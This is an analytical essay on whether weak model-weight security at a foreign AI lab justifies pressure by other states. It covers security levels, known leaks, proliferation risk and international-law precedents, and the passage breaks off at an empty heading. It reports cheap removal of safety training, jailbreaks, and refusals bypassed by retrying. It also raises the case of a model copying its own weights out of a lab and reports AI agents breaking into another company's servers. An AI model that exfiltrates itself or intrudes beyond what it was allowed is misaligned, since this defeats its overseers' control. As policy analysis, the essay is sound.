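# A foreign AI lab's weak model-weight security as grounds for demands or coercion

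## What does it mean for a lab to guard its model weights badly?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large model has billions of them, and nearly everything it can do depends on them. They are stored in files, which anyone with access can copy. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run or alter the model in any country. Weight security means the technical, physical and personnel measures that keep people from copying the weights without permission.

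A stolen model may harm people far from the lab that lost it, so the lab's security matters to more than the lab and its own government. If the state where the lab operates (the host state) lets it guard a dangerous model badly, another state (the complaining state) may object, and may want to back its objection with economic pressure or, in the extreme case, force. Whether it should is a matter of law and strategy, but we first need to establish what counts as bad security and how anyone outside the lab would know.

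### What a thief gets, and what is still missing

A thief who copies the weights skips the most expensive part of making a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, gives the reported cost of training as $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a finished model then cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word), or under seven dollars per million words. Much of the later discussion takes its vocabulary from this study.

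The thief also escapes the lab's supervision. A lab that keeps its weights private offers its model over the internet, so it can refuse requests and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. It can't do either for a copy running on someone else's machines. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not help much either. Jeffrey Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, recounts that his research group stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Llama 2 was a modest model, and the price for a current one may differ. Still, Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, says of models with public weights that the safeguards are "effectively meaningless" once a user holds the weights (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, 2026).

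A thief who steals a model's weights still needs the hardware to run it. The weights of a frontier model, one at the limit of what AI can do at the time, take up terabytes. Running such a model requires specialised chips, and running it for thousands of users requires a great many of them. How much this matters depends on what the thief wants. A group that wants help with one weapon needs only a few good answers, while a state that hopes to match the lab needs computing power on something like the lab's scale.

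Stolen weights also come without the lab's engineers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the know-how behind AI models, which is spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and the minds of staff. A thief who has only the weights has the model as it was on the day of the theft, while the lab goes on to the next version. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, but this is a small obstacle, because RAND judged in a 2024 study that the architecture is harder to protect than the weights and that a thief might work it out from them.

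The shortage of engineers may come to matter less. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, writes in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) that by early 2027 its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including AI research teams. Whoever stole such a model could use it to do some of the work of the missing engineers. This is a company's forecast about its own products, and the thief would still need the computing power.

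### Bad against whom?

For its 2024 study RAND interviewed 32 experts, fourteen of them on the staff of frontier AI companies and six from national security agencies. It then graded weight security by the strongest attacker that the measures are meant to stop. The result is a scale of five security levels:

- SL1 can likely stop amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers, and more experienced hackers who attack at random.
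- SL2 can likely stop most professionals who look for an easy opportunity and put in moderate effort.
- SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations and industrial spies in the same class.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount more than a hundred such operations a year.
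- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

On this scale, a lab's security is lax only relative to a particular attacker. The same lab may be safe from an extortion gang but vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service. If a government calls the lab lax without saying which attacker it means, nobody can answer the complaint.

A low grade does not prove carelessness. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from national security agencies, so every lab in the world fell short of it. Governments fall short too. Ladish gives the example of the F-35 fighter. The United States spent more than $50 billion on its intellectual property alone and had every reason to protect it, but lost many of the plans to China. To call a lab negligent, one has to show that it failed to take precautions it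 could reasonably have taken. That is easier to show at the bottom of the scale, because RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require. They disagreed deeply about the top of the scale, where some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone and others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state.

The scale hardly covers theft by the host state itself. RAND mostly assumed that a foreign government would try to take the weights in secret. It added that labs will find protection "significantly harder" in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. If a complaining state mainly fears that the host government will seize the model, it gains little by asking that government to improve the lab's security.

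### Where the labs stand in 2026

Most of what the public knows about labs' security comes from the labs themselves. Anthropic's documents show the limits of this evidence. Its roadmap states the goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and the company hopes and expects its present measures to continue to meet that goal. In the same passage, however, it declines to promise any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers.

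The word "most" is an important qualification here. The measures belong to ASL-3, a standard that Anthropic described in a May 2025 report as meant partly to protect weights from theft. The standard explicitly excludes attacks by state-sponsored programmes that target the company specifically, and by about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state. It is roughly equivalent to RAND's SL3.

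Anthropic's plans for stronger security are cautious. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It moved the deadline for the first phase of some more experimental projects from May 2026 to the end of September so that staff could work on the general improvements first. RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for storing the weights on a completely isolated network, but early discussions left Anthropic sceptical that isolated networks are feasible within one or two years. The company has redacted parts of its roadmap to avoid informing attackers, which is sensible but means that outsiders have to take much of the rest on trust.

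Anthropic's promises have changed too. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's public rules on safeguards, used to require stricter safeguards, including safeguards against theft of the weights, once a model passed a certain level of capability, as Anthropic explained in February 2026. If the company could not put them in place in time, it was to pause. The version of 24 February 2026 altered that commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, says the company's main reason was that a developer that slows down to build protections falls behind others that do not. The newer policy separates what Anthropic plans for itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. The industry recommendations include RAND's SL4 and protection against insiders up to the chief executive, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), but they are not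 a claim that Anthropic has reached that level of security.

OpenAI's public statements have at times been less specific. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, an article on RAND's interim findings of 2023, quotes OpenAI as saying that it gives outsiders access to its most capable models through an online interface so that the weights "remain controlled". The statement does not specify which attackers this would stop.

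Outside estimates give about the same level. Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, guessed in February 2024 that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the frontier companies at broadly SL3, which is enough against criminals and insiders but not against states. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, thinks most labs are finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with a few starting on SL4, but warns that no lab has stated this publicly. The agreement is some evidence, but these are informed guesses, and people in a small field may be repeating one another. They also concern "most labs", which is of limited use to a government concerned with one particular foreign lab.

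Labs are not expected to reach SL5, RAND's top security level, soon. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn that level into 43 concrete controls, targets 2028 or 2029 and starts with buildings, hardware and staff because those take years to arrange. As of late 2026, a leading lab can probably keep out a criminal gang but probably not a major state determined to steal its weights.

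### What is not theft

In this debate people use the word "theft" loosely, and several other events get mixed up with the copying of weights.

Some developers, such as the Chinese company Moonshot with its Kimi models, deliberately publish their weights for anyone to download. Downloading them isn't theft, and RAND notes that securing particular copies of a public model no longer has any value. Publication does affect how much danger a theft elsewhere would add, but it is a choice about access and isn't evidence of how well a lab protects the weights it wants to keep private.

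Distillation is different again because it copies some of a model's abilities without the weights ever leaving the lab. A developer puts questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on the answers, as The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* explains. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale, and a bill before Congress on the practice is called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. RAND also counts mimicry of a model among the risks that its security levels address. It still helps to distinguish distillation from weight theft, because a lab may guard its weights very well and still let its model answer too many questions from the wrong customers. The remedy for that is to monitor accounts.

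People can gain unauthorised access to a model without stealing its weights. In April 2026 a group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model then in limited release, through access that the company had given to a contractor. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats this as perhaps the most significant of several lapses at the company. The intruders took no weights, according to Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers. Anthropic could therefore cut them off, which no lab can do to someone holding a stolen copy. The article's title refers to a separate failing. For eleven months, some 50,000 people who worked on training feedback could talk to the models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. This may be more alarming than the intrusion, but it concerns safeguards on use,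 and better weight security would not have fixed it.

In the last case, there is no human thief, but a model with enough skill and access might copy its own weights to a computer outside the lab. Many of the barriers that hinder spies would also hinder the model, since a limit on what leaves the building applies to both. Anthropic's roadmap mentions monitoring insiders, "both human and AI". In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as CBS News mentions. This is not an example of a model stealing its own weights, because the agents could break in while their weights stayed where they were.

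The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a proposal for legislation, draws a similar line. Its list of "critical safety incidents" begins with the "unauthorized exfiltration" of a model's weights. The phrase does not specify who takes the weights, so it could cover a spy, an employee or the model itself.

### The known thefts

Few leaks of leading models are publicly known. In 2024 RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably a second. The clear case is LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied for it. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. Meta later published LLaMA's successor openly. In the arguable case, the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024 that a model with performance close to GPT-4's had leaked. In both cases the weights had already gone to people outside the company,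 so neither leak shows what happens when a state attacks a lab's own systems.

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights, and for details of their defences. His request suggests that even Congress has no reliable list of such attempts. Alexandra Alper, who reported on the letters for Reuters in a story that ran in French as *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, notes that few cases of stolen weights are known, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of distillation. The companies had not replied when the story appeared.

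In his letters, Khanna also wrote that a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity if it stole an advanced model, and that the United States could lose its lead in AI if China stole one. Only the first is plainly a danger to the whole world. The second would be a loss for the United States that other countries may not mind.

No theft seems to have been publicly confirmed since. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models. Its five findings deal with the spread of open-weight models and with capabilities extracted from American ones, and none is about stolen weights.

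This is little reassurance. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Ladish draws the same conclusion from leaked US National Security Agency records, in which most of the listed targets had never appeared in any public disclosure. Someone who steals weights has good reason to keep quiet, and the lab may not notice the theft because it still has its own copy. But a lack of public reports is not evidence of theft either, and a government that claims to know of a theft from secret intelligence is asking other governments to believe it without seeing the evidence.

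### The argument for pressure

The case for putting pressure on another state over a lab's weak security comes down to five premises:

1. The weakness endangers people outside the host state.
2. The host state owes those people better protection.
3. It has failed to provide that protection.
4. Other states may therefore apply pressure.
5. Pressure would make the weights safer.

A government that is right about the danger may still have no legal claim against the host state, and pressing even a sound claim could make things worse.

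The argument also has to assume the same attacker throughout. The danger sounds gravest when the imagined thief is a terrorist group, but weak security is easiest to prove when the thief is a leading intelligence service, because almost no lab can stop one. By combining the two, a state can make a serious-sounding complaint about a lab that may already be able to keep terrorists out. If terrorists are the worry, the complaining state has to show that the lab falls short of SL3. If a major state is the worry, the complaining state has to explain why that state's possession of the model would endanger outsiders, and why it asks a foreign lab for security that its own labs cannot yet achieve.

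## When does one country's weak security endanger other countries?

The theft of a badly guarded model's weights endangers other countries only if it gives someone a harmful capability that they would not otherwise have had, or would not have had nearly so soon. To judge this proliferation hazard, we have to compare what the thief can do with the weights to what the same thief could have done without them, which is sometimes a lot.

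GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Hackers on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easily they could jailbreak it (get it to ignore its safety training) and use it for hacking, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). If someone had stolen an equally capable model from a careless lab elsewhere in the same week, those hackers would have gained almost nothing, because they could already download GLM-5.2. The lab's carelessness would therefore have put people abroad in hardly any more danger.

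### What has to be true

For a given model and a given thief, the hazard depends on four conditions:

1. The model can help someone do serious harm in other countries.
2. The thief can run it.
3. The thief can get past any safeguards that come with the weights.
4. The thief can't get an equal capability another way at about the same time, above all by downloading an open-weight model.

If any of these fails, the theft may still hurt the lab, but other countries have little to fear from it.

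The cost of running a stolen model rules out fewer thieves than one might expect. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, let several models attack a simulated company network with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. One attempt with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 cost about $85 at the advertised price, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A thief can't get the advertised price and has to find suitable chips first. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's performance in large AI computing clusters and China about 15 percent, and that only 30 countries host public cloud regions with the right chips. But people rent chips across borders and smuggle them. By December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken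 up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips. The need for hardware probably stops an amateur and slows a small gang, but it is unlikely to stop a state.

Safeguards are an even weaker obstacle. Gomes describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten training examples, for less than twenty cents. When AISI tested DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro, the model sometimes refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025 for more safety testing, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions without the safeguards have appeared since. Researchers are working on "machine unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from the weights themselves. A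 model without that knowledge would be much less dangerous if stolen. Critics say that, so far, these methods either damage useful abilities or are too easy to get around.

Stealing a model's weights adds less danger if the lab's customers can already get dangerous help from the model, which may weaken another state's complaint about the lab's security. The twenty-cent experiment also worked on a closed OpenAI model through the company's own online service, without access to the weights. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and its American counterpart found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not block offensive hacking or the development of exploits (programs that make use of a security hole). Weight theft makes the greatest difference when a lab controls the use of its model well but guards the files badly.

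### How much harm could a stolen model do?

The best public evidence is about cyberattacks. AISI's simulated network, which it calls "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers in four sections. An attacker needs 32 steps to take it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. These later results appear in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

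The simulations are easier to attack than many real targets because the models start with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI says it doesn't know how the results carry over to well-defended systems. But the models' performance was probably still improving when they reached the token limit, so a thief who could use more tokens might do better.

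Models' hacking ability has also improved quickly. AISI measures the length of hacking task, in hours of human expert work, that leading models complete 80 percent of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI can't yet tell whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend. A lab whose security was adequate for last year's model may therefore now have a much more dangerous model with the same security.

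When a software maker publishes a security fix, an attacker can study it, work out what was broken, and attack people who haven't installed it yet. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser, and the model built eight working exploits on its own. From 21 fixes for the core of Windows, it built eight attacks that turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. Anthropic was testing its own product, but if the results are right, a thief in one country could use a model stolen from a lab in another to attack computers in the rest of the world.

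GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe, which is some reassurance about the model as OpenAI offers it. It is less reassuring about theft, because a thief with the weights would not be limited by the conditions OpenAI sets for customers. Some people cite the launch, and the fact that GPT-5.5 does about as well as Mythos on a range of hacking tests, to argue that the alarm about Mythos is exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* takes up this argument.

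OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest on its scale. This is the company's judgement of its own product. OpenAI has limited access to the model's full hacking abilities to a small group, but those limits would not bind someone who stole the model's weights.

The evidence on biological weapons is much less clear. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in experiments. But that knowledge does not guarantee success in the laboratory. A randomised trial published in 2026 found that help from mid-2025 AI models gave novices no significant uplift over novices without it. This is a good reason not to treat an older stolen model as a ready source of biological weapons,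 but there seems to be no comparable trial of the 2026 models, which are considerably stronger.

Theft also removes one way to detect any such risk. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and said it had banned and reported accounts. CBS News points out that the company could detect this partly because its models run on a system it oversees. It could not monitor a stolen copy in this way.

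### How soon could the thief have downloaded the same thing?

A thief's advantage lasts until an equally capable model is openly available. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the leading model in general ability, using one score that combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 percent of resampled scores, which is a generous standard. When it required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

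AISI estimates a delay of four to seven months for hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On "The Last Ones", it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a delay of six to ten months for the open models of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a delay of six to seven months for Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 in its newest figure, dated 16 October 2026. The two organisations use different tests, so we can't conclude that the gap has widened again.

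These numbers may well be too low. Developers of open models may tune them to well-known public tests, and *How far behind are open models* finds that such tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in the joint British and American tests, where models tried to exploit 41 known security flaws in the Chrome browser. Nobody can measure the gap to a model that a lab has kept entirely to itself.

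AISI also warned that its figures did not show whether open models would repeat the sudden jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. There is now some evidence that they can repeat part of it. On 29 October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic's experiment with Mythos Preview had a different design, so the result doesn't show that the models are equal. But someone who stole Mythos Preview in April to attack Firefox users would have lost much of the advantage by the end of October.

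### Why the length of the lead matters so much

A simple calculation shows how strongly the hazard depends on the lead. Suppose that thefts happen at a steady rate of *r* per year, and that an equal open-weight model appears *L* years after the lab finishes its own. The chance of a theft during the lead is then about *r* × *L*. The theft could come at any point, so on average it comes about halfway through, and the thief has the rest of the lead, *L*/2 years, as the only holder apart from the lab. Multiplying the two gives the expected time for which a thief alone has the capability:

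*rL*²/2

This approximation works well as long as a theft during the lead is fairly unlikely. The exact expression is *L* − (1 − e^(−*rL*))/*r*.

If *r* = 0.1, there is one theft every ten years on average. This rate is only an illustration, because nobody has published a reliable one. With a lead of four months, *L* is one third and the expected time is about 0.07 months, or two days. With a lead of 24 months, it is about 2.4 months. A lead six times as long makes the expected time 36 times as long, because both the chance of a theft and the time left to the thief grow sixfold.

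The two-day average understates how long a thief has when a theft occurs, because it includes many cases in which nothing happens. With the four-month lead, the chance of a theft is about 3 percent, and the thief then has two months on average. With the 24-month lead, the chance is nearly one in five, and the thief has about a year.

A complaining state has more to gain from better security when the model's lead is long. If better security halves *r*, the rate of theft, expected exposure falls by one day for the model with the short lead and by more than a month for the model with the long one. With the seven-month lag that AISI found on its longer tests, expected exposure is about six days, three times as much as with a four-month lag. A disagreement between experts over a few months' lag can therefore change the strength of a complaint considerably.

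The formula gives the same number for a model that can break into badly defended networks and one that could help somebody start a pandemic, so severity has to be considered separately. It also assumes that an equal open model will appear. If a lab never releases a model and nobody else publishes its equal, the thief's advantage has no obvious end. *L* also depends on the thief. For a criminal gang, the lead lasts until an equal model is available to download, but for a state with strong labs, it lasts only until those labs catch up.

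There may also be several thieves, or one thief who passes the weights on. If a thief posts the weights online, as happened with LLaMA in 2023, the thief soon shares the capability with everyone else, who also get it early, which is probably worse. Finally, exposure grows with the square of *L* because the calculation follows a single model. A lab that keeps making better models always has a new one to steal, and each theft gives the thief roughly the full lead. In that case, exposure per year grows in proportion to *L*, and the 24-month lead is six times as bad as the four-month one, not 36 times.

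### Can a state that allows open models complain about theft?

Governments that worry about stolen weights often encourage companies to publish their own models' weights. According to Özcan and colleagues, Brussels and Beijing both promote openness, and Washington treats advanced open models as a strategic asset. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. An obvious objection is that a state has little basis to complain when a foreign lab loses a capability to one thief if it lets its own companies give the same capability to everyone, including criminals.

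I think the objection succeeds whenever the capability really is the same.

A government that permits the release of GLM-5.2 has no good reason to call the theft of an equally capable foreign model an international danger.

The usual reply is that unreleased models are more dangerous than published ones, and the evidence so far supports this. The unreleased Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones", while the published GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11. A state could therefore consistently allow models like GLM-5.2 to be published and still worry about the theft of models like Mythos Preview. It may also have good reasons to allow open models. Gomes argues that most countries can't train advanced models and depend on open ones, and that restrictions without a supervised alternative would drive people to smugglers and unmonitored services.

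Publication, unlike theft, also helps defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Even if Papadatos is right, defenders are worse off after a secret theft than after publication, because they get no copy of the model and may not know that the attackers have one.

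But the reply works only for a while. If the complaining state would let a company publish an equal model six months later, it is objecting to the thief getting the model six months early. Six months can matter a lot, and AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before attackers have anything similar. Still, it is hard to justify coercion over a capability that the state would soon let everyone download.

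A state's position would be easier to defend if it judged publication and theft by the same standard. OpenAI made a similar comparison before it published gpt-oss. It deliberately trained a version of the model for malicious tasks, compared that version with existing models, and published gpt-oss after concluding that the version was not "substantially" more dangerous. Özcan and colleagues object that each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of releases can lead to a dangerous model even if each is only slightly more dangerous than the one before. The counterfactual test of theft has the same weakness, because it measures only the danger that one theft adds, not whether the overall level of danger is acceptable.

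Some developers of open models accept that timing matters. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it. That delay is short compared with a lead of several months. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that in mid-2025 no standard for deciding which advanced models are safe to publish was commonly adopted. A state that banned the release of the most dangerous open weights, as one proposed international agreement would require, could complain about theft much more convincingly.

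### Are stolen weights like stolen plutonium?

The word "proliferation" comes from the debate about nuclear weapons, where the central worry is fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Governments guard this material and keep count of it. The comparison is useful, but weights differ from fissile material in several ways, most of which make weights harder to protect.

Someone who steals model weights can make as many copies as they like for the price of storage, whereas someone who steals enough plutonium for one bomb can't turn it into enough for ten. The lab may also not notice the theft, because it still has the original weights, while a careful inventory can reveal missing plutonium. Police who find stolen plutonium can take it back, but if they seize a computer with stolen weights on it, they have no way of knowing how many other copies exist.

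Stolen weights are less troubling than stolen plutonium in one respect: their special advantage to the thief lasts only until others have equally capable models, whereas plutonium remains usable in weapons for thousands of years. The stolen copy still works after that and may still be dangerous, but the theft is no longer the reason for the danger.

Chips resemble fissile material more closely than weights do, because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites earlier research saying that computing power can be detected, withheld and measured. Gomes therefore wants controls built into the hardware and an international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's. Kembery doubts that controlling computing power will be enough for long, because models of a given ability keep getting cheaper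 to train. He cites a forecast that the cost falls about a thousandfold in five years.

Protecting other countries from the theft of model weights depends almost entirely on what the lab does before the theft. Other governments can ask a state that has lost plutonium to help find it, but a state can't take back the capability that stolen weights provide. If the lab notices the theft, the host state can still warn other countries to repair their systems.

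## Does international law oblige a state to make its labs secure their weights?

No treaty sets a standard for protecting model weights, and no international court has ruled on the theft of an AI model. If a host state has a duty to make its labs secure their weights, the duty must come from older, more general rules, which judges and arbitrators developed in disputes over warships, factory fumes and sea mines. Under those rules, a government probably has to make a reasonable effort against a known, serious danger to other countries. It is much less certain that the rules cover a file that a criminal copies from a private company.

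### Whose failure is it?

A complaining state can argue that the lab's conduct counts as the host state's own, or that the host state failed to supervise the lab.

The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set out rules of attribution, which determine whose conduct counts as a state's. A private company's acts count as the state's only in special cases: when the company is using governmental powers given to it by law, when the state directs or controls the conduct in question, or when the state later adopts the conduct as its own. Licences, subsidies, government contracts and state ownership are not normally enough. If an American or Chinese firm leaves its servers badly protected, the lapse is ordinarily the firm's. It might count as the state's if a ministry ran the lab, or ordered it to keep the weights on a particular unsafe system.

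Even if the lab's conduct were attributed to the host state, the complaining state would still have to show that the conduct broke an international obligation, and leaving model weights poorly protected doesn't break one by itself. The more promising claim is that the host state failed in its own duty of due diligence, which requires it to take reasonable measures to keep activities under its control from seriously harming other states. That claim doesn't require attributing the lab's conduct to the state.

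### The warships from Liverpool

During the American Civil War, the Confederacy (the breakaway southern states) obtained warships from private British shipyards while Britain was officially neutral. The best known, the *Alabama*, was built in Liverpool and took on its guns and equipment near the Azores from two supply ships sent from Britain. It is said to have captured and destroyed 70 American vessels. The Geneva arbitration tribunal ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other ships (*The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims*, 1872).

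The tribunal held Britain liable for the *Alabama* because it had not tried hard enough to stop the ship from sailing. Nobody had to show that the British government built the ship or wanted it to sail. It was enough that Britain had fallen short of the diligence required of a neutral government, which the tribunal said must be "in exact proportion to the risks" that its failure creates for others. American diplomats had warned Britain while the ship was under construction, and the order to detain it came too late to carry out. Britain could not excuse itself by arguing that its laws gave it too little power to act, or that a court in Nassau had acquitted another of the ships, the *Florida*. A host state therefore could not defend itself simply by showing that its domestic law has no rules on weight security, or that the lab complied with whatever rules there were.

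But the tribunal held Britain responsible for only some of the ships with a British connection. The *Shenandoah* left London as a merchant vessel, and all five arbitrators agreed that Britain was not at fault at that stage. Three of the five found Britain at fault, but only from the time the ship stopped in Melbourne, where it secretly recruited men. For five other ships, the tribunal unanimously found no failure by Britain.

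The award is a limited precedent because it concerned neutrality in wartime and the tribunal applied rules that the two countries had agreed in advance. According to *The Treaty of Washington*, a history of that agreement, Britain denied that the rules had been part of international law during the war but consented to be judged by them. One of the rules is still the closest historical parallel to stolen weights, because it required a neutral government to prevent the *departure* of a ship specially adapted for war. Unlike a lab whose weights are stolen, however, the shipyard was supplying a customer, the Confederacy.

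### Fumes and mines

The *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, concerned fumes from a private metal smelter in British Columbia that had damaged land across the border in Washington State. The arbitrators held that a state may not let others use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. Canada therefore had to ensure that the company's conduct met this standard. The case helps a state complaining about a foreign lab because the polluter was a private business. It differs from a theft of model weights, however, because the fumes crossed the border without anyone stealing them, and scientists could measure the damage.

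On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters off the Greek island of Corfu. Britain counted 44 dead and 42 injured. It tried to prove that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's help, but the International Court of Justice found the proof too weak in its *Corfu Channel* judgment (1949). Although the minelayer remained unknown, the court held Albania responsible because it found that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge and that Albania had failed to warn the ships.

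Governments seldom admit what they knew, so it matters how the court established that Albania knew about the minelaying. A state's control over its territory did not by itself prove knowledge. But because that control keeps outsiders from collecting direct evidence, the court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence that left no reasonable doubt. Albania had watched the strait closely and had fired at passing ships. The nearest mine was only 500 metres from the shore, and the minelayers would have needed at least two hours. The court's naval experts tested whether people on the coast would have noticed them. On a moonless night, observers there could hear a blacked-out motor ship 1,800 metres away.

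Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy returned without Albania's consent and swept the strait, cutting 22 mines. Britain defended this partly as a way to secure evidence and partly as self-help. The International Court of Justice found Albania responsible for the explosions by 11 votes to 5, but ruled unanimously that the minesweeping violated Albania's sovereignty, according to the court's summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). Britain was right about the danger and about Albania's failure in its duty, but it still broke the law by dealing with the danger itself. The same ruling would count against a government that wanted to break into a foreign lab's network to inspect or repair its defences.

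### The 2001 articles on prevention

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) give the most detailed account of what a state must do before harm occurs. They are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly "took note" of them, as Pemmaraju, the commission's former special rapporteur on the subject, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023). A court could still treat parts of them as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states because they follow it in the belief that they are legally required to.

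Under the articles, a host state must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm abroad or at least minimise the risk. It must require permission for hazardous activities and base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm to other countries. Where a private company runs the activity, the state must set up suitable rules and apply them, but it does not have to involve itself in operations.

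The commission says a state must take the care expected of "a good Government", and more care as the danger grows. Care that was reasonable a few years ago may no longer be enough, so governments have to keep up with technology. Even well-run states can fall short. After the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland acknowledged that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry diligently enough to prevent the accident.

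A state that has reasonable grounds to fear harm can also ask the host state to look at the activity again, and must explain its fears in a documented statement. If the host state disagrees, it must give documented reasons, and the complaining state can then require consultations. During these, the complaining state can ask for feasible precautions and, where appropriate, a temporary suspension of the activity, but it cannot veto the activity.

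### What would a host state owe its neighbours over a lab?

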